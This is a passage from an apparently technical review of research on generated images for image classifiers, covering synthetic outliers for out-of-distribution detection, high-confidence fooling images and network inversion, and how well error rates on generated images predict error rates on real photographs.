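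Training on images made by simply prompting a diffusion model with words for unknown things gave an FPR95 of 21.93%. Repainting therefore accounts for most of the improvement over NegLabel, which supports the idea that images of unknown things should share the background and style of known images.

#### GOOD: steering every step with the classifier

In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) steer the picture while the diffusion model is removing noise. The prompt names a known class, such as "hen", so the picture starts out close to that class. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture and moves it in the direction that raises the classifier's energy. Another version moves the picture away from the nearest training images in the classifier's feature space.

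Small moves still produce an ordinary hen, and large ones produce something that no longer resembles the training images at all. Gao and colleagues therefore pooled pictures made with 25 combinations of settings instead of searching for a single best distance. They used 23,000 pictures, less than a quarter as many as BOOD.

The average FPR95 was 17.68% on ImageNet-100, about half of BOOD's 35.37%. On CIFAR-100 it was 19.50%, and BOOD did better. On ImageNet-100, an ordinary classifier with energy as its score had an FPR95 of 48.68%, and training on the generated pictures lowered it to 30.82%. The rest of the drop came from a new score that combines energy with distance in the feature space. The program sets the balance between them by comparing the whole test set with known images, which a system that has to judge one image at a time could not do. So 30.82% is the better figure to compare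 with BOOD's.

Many of GOOD's hens have distorted combs, feathers or claws but still look like hens. GOOD trains the classifier to treat these pictures as unknown, although someone testing recognition might want it to label them "hen". Accuracy on the known classes fell only from 87.64% to 87.16%, but these figures come from ordinary photographs and do not show how the classifier treats unusual hens.

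### Similar unknown classes remain hard

Most of the unknown images in these comparisons are very different from the known ones. For CIFAR-100, they include house numbers, textures and pictures of rooms. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that such tests are unrealistic, and that errors matter more on classes closely related to the known ones, such as a breed of animal missing from the training set.

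On sets of unknown classes chosen to be close to ImageNet's, SynOOD's FPR95 was 71.68%, only about three points better than NegLabel's 74.74%. At that rate, it would wrongly accept more than two thirds of these images as belonging to known classes. Its AUROC was 0.776, while one method without generated unknowns reached 0.822. However, that method had trained on all of ImageNet, and SynOOD had trained on only 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

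Vaze and colleagues measured the effect of similarity directly by testing ImageNet classifiers on an easy set and a hard set of unknown classes, each with 1,000 classes. The hard classes were closer to the known ones in ImageNet's category hierarchy. The AUROC of the raw score was 0.787 on the easy set and 0.728 on the hard one. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006.

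Karzanov and Detyniecki create unknowns in the classifier's feature space, without generating images. They start from the average features of a class and move in a direction in which the training images hardly vary. They measure how unusual held-out known images are and stop between the 95th and 99th percentiles of that measure. This gives a definite rule for avoiding unknowns that are too easy or too close to the known classes, and they report better results than earlier methods on unknown classes similar to the known ones. Working in feature space also saves the computation needed to generate images, but it leaves no image that a person could inspect to check whether an "unknown" really shows a known class.

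### Can generated unknowns serve as a benchmark?

All these methods use generated images for training and real ones for the final test. A benchmark of generated unknowns would be useful when real ones are scarce, as with rare factory defects. It would need to rank detectors correctly, but not to predict their exact scores.

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, tested this with ten detectors. Each used a different pretrained network and flagged an image if its features were far from those of normal images. In each task, one species of bird or flower, or one factory product, counted as normal. To create an artificial anomaly, the researchers blended the inner features of two normal images while a diffusion model redrew one of them. These images had realistic textures and backgrounds but often the wrong shapes.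 The method works with as few as ten normal images and needs no further training.

They then ranked the ten detectors by AUROC on the artificial anomalies and again on real ones. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.866 for both birds and flowers when all other species served as the real anomalies, which means the two rankings agreed on 42 of the 45 pairs of detectors. With only the hardest other species, the correlation was 0.777 for flowers and 0.644 for birds, and the result for birds was not statistically significant after correction for repeated tests.

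The generated anomalies also helped in choosing a detector for one particular species. For birds, selecting with them found the best of the ten detectors in 109 of 200 tasks, while the largest network was best in 32. With the hardest other species, these counts fell to 66 and 11, and the selected detectors had an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.653 for the largest network and 0.826 for a perfect choice.

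The method did not work for factory products. The correlations were not significant, and on one of the two collections the chosen detectors were worse on average than the largest network. Real defects in these products are often small and local, such as a bent pin on a chip, while the diffusion model changes the whole picture. Photographs from TinyImageNet could not be used to rank the detectors because nearly every detector rejected them almost perfectly. Kong and Ramanan's point about easy fakes therefore applies to benchmarks as well as to training.

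These detectors had only one normal class, so the results are indirect evidence about classifiers with many classes. Weiss and colleagues studied many-class classifiers of digits and clothing. They compared 16 supervisors, which are programs that flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. They generated truly ambiguous images, such as shapes between two digits, and tested the supervisors on these and on invalid, out-of-distribution and adversarial images. The supervisors that were best at flagging ambiguous images tended to be worse at flagging the other three kinds, so a ranking based on one kind of generated image can be wrong for another.

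Weiss and colleagues also warn against building a test set with the same technique it is meant to test. They criticise an earlier collection of ambiguous digits because its makers filtered the images with two methods for predicting misclassification, which could make the images unusually easy for similar supervisors and unusually hard for others. GOOD's pictures would have this problem as a benchmark because the program raises their energy on purpose, which would give detectors that measure energy an unfair advantage. Holding out a few real classes, as Neal and colleagues did, avoids this problem and needs no new labels, but the classifier then has to learn without those classes.

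## Why are some counterfeits classified with near-certainty?

A search or a generator can also produce images optimized only for high confidence. These images don't have to look like any class to a person, and many look like static.

Counterfeits can be classified with near-certainty partly because softmax only compares the classes with one another. With ten classes, the top class gets a confidence of 99.99% once its raw score leads every other score by about 11.4. A few features that favour one class over the others can produce that lead, even if the image has none of the class's other features.

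### Images that people cannot recognise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for these images with an evolutionary algorithm. Their program stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round it randomly altered one of the stored images, ran the classifier on the result, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the new one scored higher. For an MNIST network, fewer than 50 generations were enough to turn random pixels into a different image of static for each of the ten digits, which the network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

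AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The median was 88% after only 5,000 generations when the search instead evolved small networks that calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

Many of these patterns contained a feature that distinguishes the class from others. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange on the blue of water. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from parts regardless of how they fit together.

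In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the test on two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and added a simpler search. The search starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps each change that raises the confidence in the target class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50, with only about 1% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, with about 4% changed. ResNet-50's mean confidence was lower, at 79.5%, because the search worked less well for some classes. Both designs are more than five years old, so these results don't show how the best current classifiers would do.

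Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. They did this 15 times in a row on MNIST, and each new network was as easy to fool as the last. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence for fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that a network can tell computed patterns from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of pattern generator into the extra class, so it had partly learned the generator's style.

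Gupta and colleagues got much less protection from an extra class. The same pattern search still reached a median of 84.0% on a retrained AlexNet, compared with 90.8% before retraining, probably because they retrained only the final layer, which left the features unchanged. With three times as many attempts, their own search reached 99.7% on the retrained ResNet-50.

### How confidence can grow with distance

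Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, the ReLU network, becomes almost certain about nearly any input if the input's pixel values are multiplied by a large enough number. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class, plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

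Now multiply every pixel value of an image x by a growing number α. The scaled image moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the score of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k holds the weights for class k in that region and a_k is the constant. The lead of one class over another grows in proportion to α. Suppose there are two classes, v·x is 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other, and the constants are zero. The lead is 0.3 at α = 1, 3 at α = 10 and 9 at α = 30, which gives confidences of 57%, 95% and 99.99%.

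The proof assumes that the classes have different weights in the outer regions, which is a mild assumption for a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help, because a larger α cancels it out.

Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these valid images, depending on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was only 8.1.

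Softmax produces high confidence far from the training data only if the differences between class scores keep growing with distance. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which calculate each score from an input's closeness to the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so softmax gives each class about the same confidence.

Their remedy for ordinary networks is to train on noise as well as real images. For each noise image, the program searches similar images for the one the network classifies with the highest confidence, then trains the network to be unsure about it. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on such worst-case noise from 100% to 11% without reducing accuracy. Average confidence also fell on house numbers, from 80% to 26%, but stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100.

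### Training a generator to satisfy the classifier

The searches above start again for every image or set of images. Suhail and Sethi instead train a generator to produce what they call Confidently Classified Counterfeits. Their method is a form of network inversion, which works backwards from a desired output to an input that produces it. They train a classifier in the usual way and then freeze it. The generator receives a latent vector and a requested class and produces an image. The frozen classifier labels the image, and the program uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator. No discriminator compares the images with real ones, so they don't have to be realistic.

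The training objective has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{Cosine} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{Ortho}$$

The Greek letters are weights. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024) gives the formula for each term in an earlier version of the method.

The KL and cross-entropy terms reward the generator for getting the requested label. Let y be the target, with one number per class, and q the classifier's confidences. The terms are

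$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_i y_i \log\frac{y_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_i y_i \log q_i$$

In the 2024 version, the target for the KL term was soft, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes. The KL term then pulled the confidence in the top class towards 0.6, and the cross-entropy term, which used only the top class as its label, pulled it towards 1. Suhail and Sethi replaced the soft target with a one-hot one, which is 1 for the requested class c and 0 for the others. Every part of both sums with yᵢ = 0 vanishes, which leaves

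$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = 1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{q_c} = -\log q_c = \mathcal{L}_{CE}$$

The two terms are therefore identical and add up to (α + β)(−log q_c), so adding the KL term has the same effect as giving the cross-entropy term more weight. The near-certainty comes from the one-hot target, which sets the desired confidence at 1.

The cosine and orthogonality terms encourage variety. The program takes the classifier's internal features for a batch of N generated images and computes

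$$\mathcal{L}_{Cosine} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos\theta_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Ortho} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij} - \delta_{ij})^2$$

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the features of images i and j, Gᵢⱼ is their inner product, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same image and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for features that point the same way, 0 for features at right angles and −1 for features that point in opposite directions, so a lower average cosine means more varied images. The orthogonality term is zero when every image's features have length 1 and are at right angles to those of every other image.

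None of the four terms refers to the training images, so nothing in the objective pushes the generator away from them. Suhail, Tang and Sethi even use one-hot targets to reconstruct images that resemble the training data, though they add other terms for this, such as a penalty on noisy pixels. Optimizing for high confidence can therefore produce either familiar or strange images.

#### What the examples support

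Suhail and Sethi tested the method on small convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their evidence is a set of example images for all ten classes of each dataset, which the networks classify with confidence close to 1. They describe the images as distinctly different from anything in the training data, but they don't measure the difference, for instance by the distance to the nearest training image, or report how often the generator succeeds.

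The examples are good evidence that these small classifiers can be nearly certain about images that look strange, which is consistent with what Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014. They can't show how common such images are, how reliably a trained generator finds them, or whether larger classifiers have the same weakness. *Fooling machine learning models* (Hu and Pang, 2025) reports that, when gradients were available, classifiers built to recognize other things gave GAN-made faces a chosen label 97% to 100% of the time. Those rates measure how often the classifiers gave the chosen label, not how often they did so with high confidence.

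Borji (2026) measured both confidence and distance in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, though without a generator. The method starts from a real image and changes its pixels by at least a set amount while keeping the classifier's original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, the largest change was equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly nine times the usual bound for adversarial examples. A ResNet-18's confidence stayed close to 1.

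Five people recognised about 8% of the most altered images, compared with 85% of the originals. The 8% rests on only 12 judgements, but the result for the next-largest change was similar, at 9% of 23. A different network still gave the original label to 48.5% of the most altered images, so some trace of their subject remained. These results are solid evidence that the classifier can remain nearly certain after changes that make an image unrecognisable to people, but less clear evidence that its answer has no basis in the image.

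Borji also tested ways of flagging these images. Thresholds on confidence and on energy flagged none, but a threshold on Mahalanobis distance flagged them all. This distance measures how far an image's internal features are from those typical of the training classes, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. With a small vision transformer, however, the Mahalanobis threshold flagged only 43% to 50% of the images.

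### Adding the inverted images to a garbage class

In *TIE* (training, inversion and exclusion), Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) use inversion during training to address the problem. The classifier has an extra "garbage" class, which at first contains only random noise. After each pass through the training data, a generator learns to invert the current classifier, and the program moves uncertain inverted images into the garbage class for the next pass.

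For confidences p₁ to p_m over the m classes, including garbage, the uncertainty score simplifies to

$$u = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{1 - 1/m}$$

The score is 0 when one class has all the confidence and 1 when every class has the same share. An inverted image goes into the garbage class if its score is more than half a standard deviation above the training images' average.

Under this rule, an image classified with 99.9% confidence has a score of about 0.002 when there are 11 classes, so it will usually stay below the threshold. TIE therefore collects doubtful images and tends to leave out the near-certain ones, which were the original reason for concern. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Suhail, Shaik and Sethi, 2025) describes a version from earlier the same year that put all the inverted images into the garbage class.

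The cosine term in TIE's printed objective also works against the paper's stated aim of variety. The term is the average of 1 − cos θᵢⱼ, which is 0 when all the features point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, so minimising it would reward similar images. It also has the largest weight, starting at 10 and rising to 100. The 2024 formula has the right sign, so the TIE formula may just be a misprint, but anyone who implements it as printed would push the generator away from variety.

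#### Results on simple and harder data

Suhail and colleagues trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on images from the other five. The classifier should assign these images to its garbage class. A second check then applies a threshold to any images it assigns to other classes. The FPR95 figures below cover only the images that reach this second check, so they are not comparable with the FPR95 of a complete detector. Each range covers the five test datasets.

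| Training data | Unfamiliar images caught by the garbage class | FPR95 on the rest, Mahalanobis distance | FPR95 on the rest, TIE's uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90–99% | 0–1% | 7–46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85–96% | 0.4–9% | 13–67% |
| SVHN | 84–95% | 5–81% | 15–96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81–98% | 12–95% | 61–82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80–98% | 18–88% | 67–78% |
| TinyImageNet | 82–94% | 22–75% | 64–77% |

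The garbage class clearly works better with the inverted images. When it contained only noise, it caught between 23% and 47% of the unfamiliar images. Suhail and colleagues emphasise a near-zero FPR95, which holds for MNIST and roughly for Fashion-MNIST, where the averages with Mahalanobis distance are 0.2% and 3%. These low rates depend on using that distance, since TIE's own uncertainty score does much worse on both datasets.

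The second check sometimes adds little on harder data. When the training data was CIFAR-10, the garbage class caught 81.4% of the TinyImageNet images, and the Mahalanobis threshold accepted 94.8% of the rest. The two stages together would therefore accept about 18% of the TinyImageNet images. Suhail and colleagues reported that, in an earlier version of the method, even the least confident answer on a familiar image was more confident than the most confident error on an unfamiliar one. If that were true of TIE, thresholds on its uncertainty score would give an FPR95 of zero, but the lowest value in any test was about 7%.

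All these tests used images from other datasets. Suhail and colleagues did not freeze the finished TIE classifier and train a new generator to fool it. That test would matter most here, because Nguyen and colleagues found new fooling images for their MNIST networks after every round of retraining.

### Classifying by generation

Another approach tests how well a model of each class can reproduce the image. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a model that estimates how probable an image is could expose fooling images, but the generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet.

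*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes an MNIST classifier built from ten generators, one per digit. The program searches each generator's latent space for the output closest to the image, measured by squared pixel differences, and labels the image with the digit whose generator gives the closest match. If even that match is poor, the program can reject the image. High confidence therefore requires the match to be close, not just closer than those for the other digits.

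This classifier was 97.81% accurate with GANs and 98.35% accurate with VAEs, slightly less than an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues then mixed the MNIST test digits with 31,460 characters from other alphabets, after removing some that looked like digits. An ordinary network gave 5,644 of these images a confidence that the computer represented as exactly 1, and 343 of them were not digits. No confidence threshold could have separated those 343 from the real digits in that group. The generator-based classifier's error rate fell to zero as the threshold became stricter.

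When the generators selected which images to reject and the ordinary network labelled the rest, the combination did at least as well as the network alone at every threshold.

These tests used real characters, not images made to fool the generators. Pixel distance should make the generators harder to fool, but it measures likeness crudely, and the generator for 8s could sometimes draw a passable 5. A neural network could judge likeness better, but Wang and colleagues warn that the search could then find images that score well without looking similar, which would bring back the original problem.

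They also did not expect the generators of 2017 to handle ImageNet. Generators have improved greatly since then, but one that can reproduce almost anything is not useful for rejecting unfamiliar images. The ImageNet validators that Riccio and Tonella tested had this problem.

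## Do failures on generated images predict failures on real ones?

A classifier's users will mostly give it photographs, and its errors on generated images may not carry over to them. Suppose it labels a generated picture "cat" when people have confirmed that the picture shows a dog. The classifier may have reacted to something that only the generator puts into images, and may still label photographs of dogs correctly. Conversely, if the generator produces unusually clear dogs, the classifier may do well on them and still fail on ordinary snapshots.

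### Traces and tidy pictures

Many generators build an image by enlarging a small grid of numbers in stages, which can leave a faint, regular pattern in the pixels. A network can detect this pattern even though people rarely notice it. Even the final decoding step in a system like Stable Diffusion alters fine detail.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) passed ImageNet photographs through the encoders and decoders of three diffusion models without generating anything new. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these copies and tested it on untouched photographs. Its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 73.0% after training on the originals. When they kept only the fine detail in the images, accuracy was 51.6% with the originals and between 37% and 38% with the copies. With only the coarse detail, it was 64.5% with the originals and about 63% with the copies.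 This suggests that the copies preserved broad shapes but not much of the fine texture.

Networks can learn to rely on differences between generated and real images. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, used CIFAKE, which contains Stable Diffusion pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In one experiment, they trained three networks on real photographs of frogs and generated pictures of the other nine classes, then tested them on real photographs of all ten. Compared with training only on generated pictures, this raised the share of real frogs that the networks recognised by 66 to 92 percentage points. But the share of "frog" labels that were correct fell by 42 to 69 percentage points, and the networks recognised fewer images of every other class. Frogs were the only real photographs in the training set, so the networks probably learned to associate real photographs in general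 with the label "frog".

A classifier trained only on photographs cannot have learned to link a generator's traces with a particular class. These unfamiliar traces can still shift its scores, and nobody can tell in advance toward which class.

Random samples from newer generators could have the opposite effect and make a classifier look better than it is. Adamkiewicz and colleagues observed that these generators often put the object in the centre, clearly visible, against a blurred or plain background. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs classified pictures from newer generators more accurately than those from older ones. CLIP recognised about 94% of the candidate pictures for ImageNet-D, before Zhang and colleagues selected the hard ones, but only 74.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

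### What can be guaranteed

Let P be the distribution of the real images that a classifier will receive, and Q the distribution of the generated ones. Assume that an image has the same correct label whether it is real or generated. People must first remove generated images whose labels are wrong. Let E be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's error rate is then P(E) on real images and Q(E) on generated ones.

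The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images:

$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Since E is one of the sets that A can stand for, it follows that

$$|P(E) - Q(E)| \le TV(P,Q)$$

If the distance were 0.05 and the classifier got 12% of generated images wrong, its error rate on real images would have to lie between 7% and 17%.

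Nobody can calculate this distance directly for photographs, but a detector of generated images gives a minimum value for it. Let A now be the set of images that the detector labels "real". The detector's balanced accuracy a is the average of the share of real images it gets right and the share of generated images it gets right:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(A) + 1 - Q(A)\right]$$

Rearranging gives P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1, so the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1. If a detector is 75% accurate, the distance is at least 0.5. If it is 99% accurate, the distance is at least 0.98, so the two error rates could in principle differ by 98 points or more, which makes the guarantee worthless.

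A detector's poor accuracy does not restore the guarantee, because it sets only a lower bound on the distance between the distributions. If the accuracy is 55%, the distance is at least 0.10, but a better detector might show that it is far larger. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, therefore train several kinds of network for most of their comparisons and report the best result. They note that even if every network does no better than guessing, the distributions may still differ.

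A good detector doesn't show that the error rates differ, either. If a generator produced perfect photographs except that one corner pixel was always the same shade of green, a detector could spot nearly all of them, but a classifier that ignores the corner would have the same error rate on both kinds of image. Rafi and colleagues came close to this case when they checked their method. They altered MNIST digits with blur or noise so slight that people could barely see the change, and a network still separated the altered digits from the originals with over 90% accuracy. The distance was therefore at least 0.8, yet a digit classifier would presumably make almost the same errors on both sets.

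A different assumption gives a guarantee that doesn't require the distributions to overlap. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, consider a classifier with two classes whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. They write f*(x) for the corresponding score under the true labelling rule, and assume that the two scores can change no faster than the rates L_f and L* as the image changes. Around each generated image x that the classifier gets right, neither score can change sign within the radius

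$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

If the scores are 2 and 3 and the rates are 4 and 10, the radius is 0.3, the smaller of 2/4 and 3/10. The classifier also gives the best possible answer for any real image within 0.3 of that generated one. Its error rate on real images therefore exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at most the share of real images outside all of these regions. This bound is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows how quickly the true rule changes, and a large network's score may change so fast that the regions are tiny.

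### How easily networks tell real from generated

Odunlami and colleagues tested current generators on pictures with closely matched content. They took 10,400 real photographs from eight ImageNet categories, four of big cats and four of bears, and had a vision-language model caption each one. Three generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image) made a picture from every caption, and HunyuanImage 3.0 made 1,000. A network not trained on ImageNet separated the real photographs from the generated ones almost perfectly.

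Odunlami and colleagues also built a classifier to show what could go wrong without the guarantee. They trained it on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, so anyone who tested it only on generated images would have thought it was excellent. They say that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a network.

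Generated images are also easy to tell from real ones at low resolution. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, used three recent generators to make 60,000 pictures of CIFAR-10's classes and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Their detectors were 97% to 99.9% accurate on pictures from those generators. Accuracy dropped to between 79% and 96% on pictures from a fourth generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which was left out of training.

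If the only differences were faint pixel patterns, a tester could remove them by blurring or shrinking both sets before using the images. Rafi and colleagues tried this and many other ways of discarding information, training new detectors each time. The table shows the best detector's accuracy on real faces and faces from three generators. The original images were 256 by 256 pixels.

| What the detector receives | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
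|---|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Image shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Image shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Image shrunk to a single pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Edges only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of the facial regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

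The detectors approached chance only when almost none of the face was left. The 75% accuracy from landmarks is striking because they contain no colour or texture. It means a distance of at least 0.5, so the generators seem to produce some poses or proportions too often and others too rarely. Pixel traces could still explain part of the difference, because another network located the landmarks and the traces may have affected where it placed them.

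Rafi and colleagues got similar results with ImageNet photographs and four text-to-image generators. Even when each picture was a single pixel, the detector was 59% to 69% accurate. Khan and colleagues point out that the source of these pictures, the GenImage collection, mixes resolutions and prompts. Some of the separation may therefore come from how the collection was put together. All the generators in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, but the near-perfect separation in the two studies of newer generators suggests that the problem persists.

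### How closely the error rates agree

Without the guarantee, the only way to find out how well errors on generated images predict errors on real ones is to measure both. Khan and colleagues did this for 17 classifiers that had learned CIFAR-10's classes from real photographs and not trained on the generated images. The table gives error rates for six of them.

| Classifier | Error on real images | Error on generated images |
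|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.9% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| MNASNet-1.0 | 18.3% | 25.7% |

All 17 classifiers did worse on the generated pictures than on the real ones, with error rates 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. The error rates differed by 1.8 to 9.1 points, far less than the 99.8 points that the accuracy of the best detector would allow. The classifiers ranked in much the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The generated pictures were therefore good for ranking these classifiers but poor for estimating their error rates.

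Wrong labels can explain only a little of the increase. Swin-Base disagreed with 3.1% of the labels, so unless it often made the same mistakes as the generators, at most about 3% of the labels were wrong. The prompts probably explain more, since a fifth of them asked for difficult pictures, such as ones with the object partly hidden or cut off by the frame. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' pictures were easier when the prompt was only a class name, and detailed captions made them more varied. So whether a generated test is easier or harder than a real one depends partly on the prompts.

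The size of the increase also depended on the classifiers' earlier training. Seven of them, apparently trained only on CIFAR-10, lost 7.4 to 9.1 points of accuracy on the generated images. The other ten were first trained on other photographs, and all but the small MNASNet lost only 1.8 to 4.3 points. As a result, ViT-Base/16 was less than one point ahead of DenseNet-121 on real images but more than six points ahead on generated ones. The wider training may have prepared the ten for unfamiliar images of every kind, including real ones, or it may only have made them less sensitive to traces left by the generators. Testing the classifiers on new photographs of the ten classes would show which explanation is right.

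#### Ninety networks and thirteen generators

Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks with widely varying designs on generated images alone, then tested them on both held-out generated images and real ones. For each generator, networks with lower error on its images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For Qwen-Image, r² was 0.92, so error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones.

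That is encouraging, but it was the highest value among the four generators, and the networks ranged from simple designs to modern ones. A measure that separates weak networks from strong ones can still be useless for choosing between two good ones. The networks were also trained on generated images, while a classifier under test has usually been trained on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues still call the error on synthetic images an unreliable guide to real performance.

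To compare 13 text-to-image models, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100,000 pictures from each. The pictures covered 200 ImageNet classes, and each prompt was only the class name. They then tested each network on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs.

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on the same generator's images | Accuracy on real photographs |
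|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL (2023) | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 73.0% |

In this experiment, higher scores on generated images tended to go with lower scores on real ones. Many of the newer generators produced little variety within each class, so the classes were easy to tell apart, but the network learned little about the variety in photographs. Together, the two experiments suggest that a tester can compare different classifiers on one generator's images, but should not compare scores from different generators.

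The 9.9% is more relevant to repairing classifiers than to testing them, and Qwen-Image could still be useful for testing a classifier trained on photographs. Khan and colleagues trained their 17 classifiers further on generated pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 98.7% on generated pictures but fell from 93.7% to 52.0% on real ones. A developer who checked the repair only on generated pictures would have missed that drop. The damage is not inevitable, since ViT-Base/16 kept its 95% accuracy on real pictures.

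#### When the generated images are at fault

Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, report one of the largest gaps between accuracy on real and synthetic images. They tested VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, on real and synthetic pictures of cats and dogs, and counted an answer as correct if any suitable breed or species was among the network's top three labels. VGG16 was right on 83.4% of the real pictures and 14.7% of the synthetic ones. A smaller network, MobileNetV3, scored 88.3% and 15.3%.

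The synthetic pictures came from Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine, rather than a model trained on photographs, so they are not counterfeit images in the sense used here. They showed only 13 cats and 10 dogs, all fairly crude 3D models, from many angles and in different lighting. A single badly made cat could therefore cause thousands of errors. The networks often labelled the cats as household objects such as chests, umbrellas or curtains, and they did worst in poor lighting or against busy backgrounds.

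The pictures probably caused most of the failures, since two different networks failed on about 85% of them. But Smutny and Jones judged the pictures' quality only with the networks, so nobody knows how many a person would have recognised. The pictures did contain some useful information, because a version of VGG16 that learned to tell cats from dogs using only the synthetic pictures was 96.4% accurate on real ones. However, it had already learned from ImageNet and had only two classes to choose from.

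Paxton and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the choice of generator. They used the Stable Diffusion pictures in CIFAKE and made a second set of the same ten classes with another diffusion model, EDM. They trained networks on each set and tested them on real photographs, scoring each class by its F-measure, which reflects both missed and false identifications and is at most 1. MobileNetV2 scored 0.12 for frogs and 0.65 for ships when trained on the Stable Diffusion pictures, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 when trained on real photographs. Training on the EDM pictures gave results close to those from training on real photographs.

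Stable Diffusion's frogs were also unusually far from real frogs when the researchers used DINOv2, a network that learns visual features without labels, to compare the images. Someone using only Stable Diffusion might have concluded that frogs are hard to learn, when the problem was mostly with that generator's frogs.

#### Agreement on unusual images

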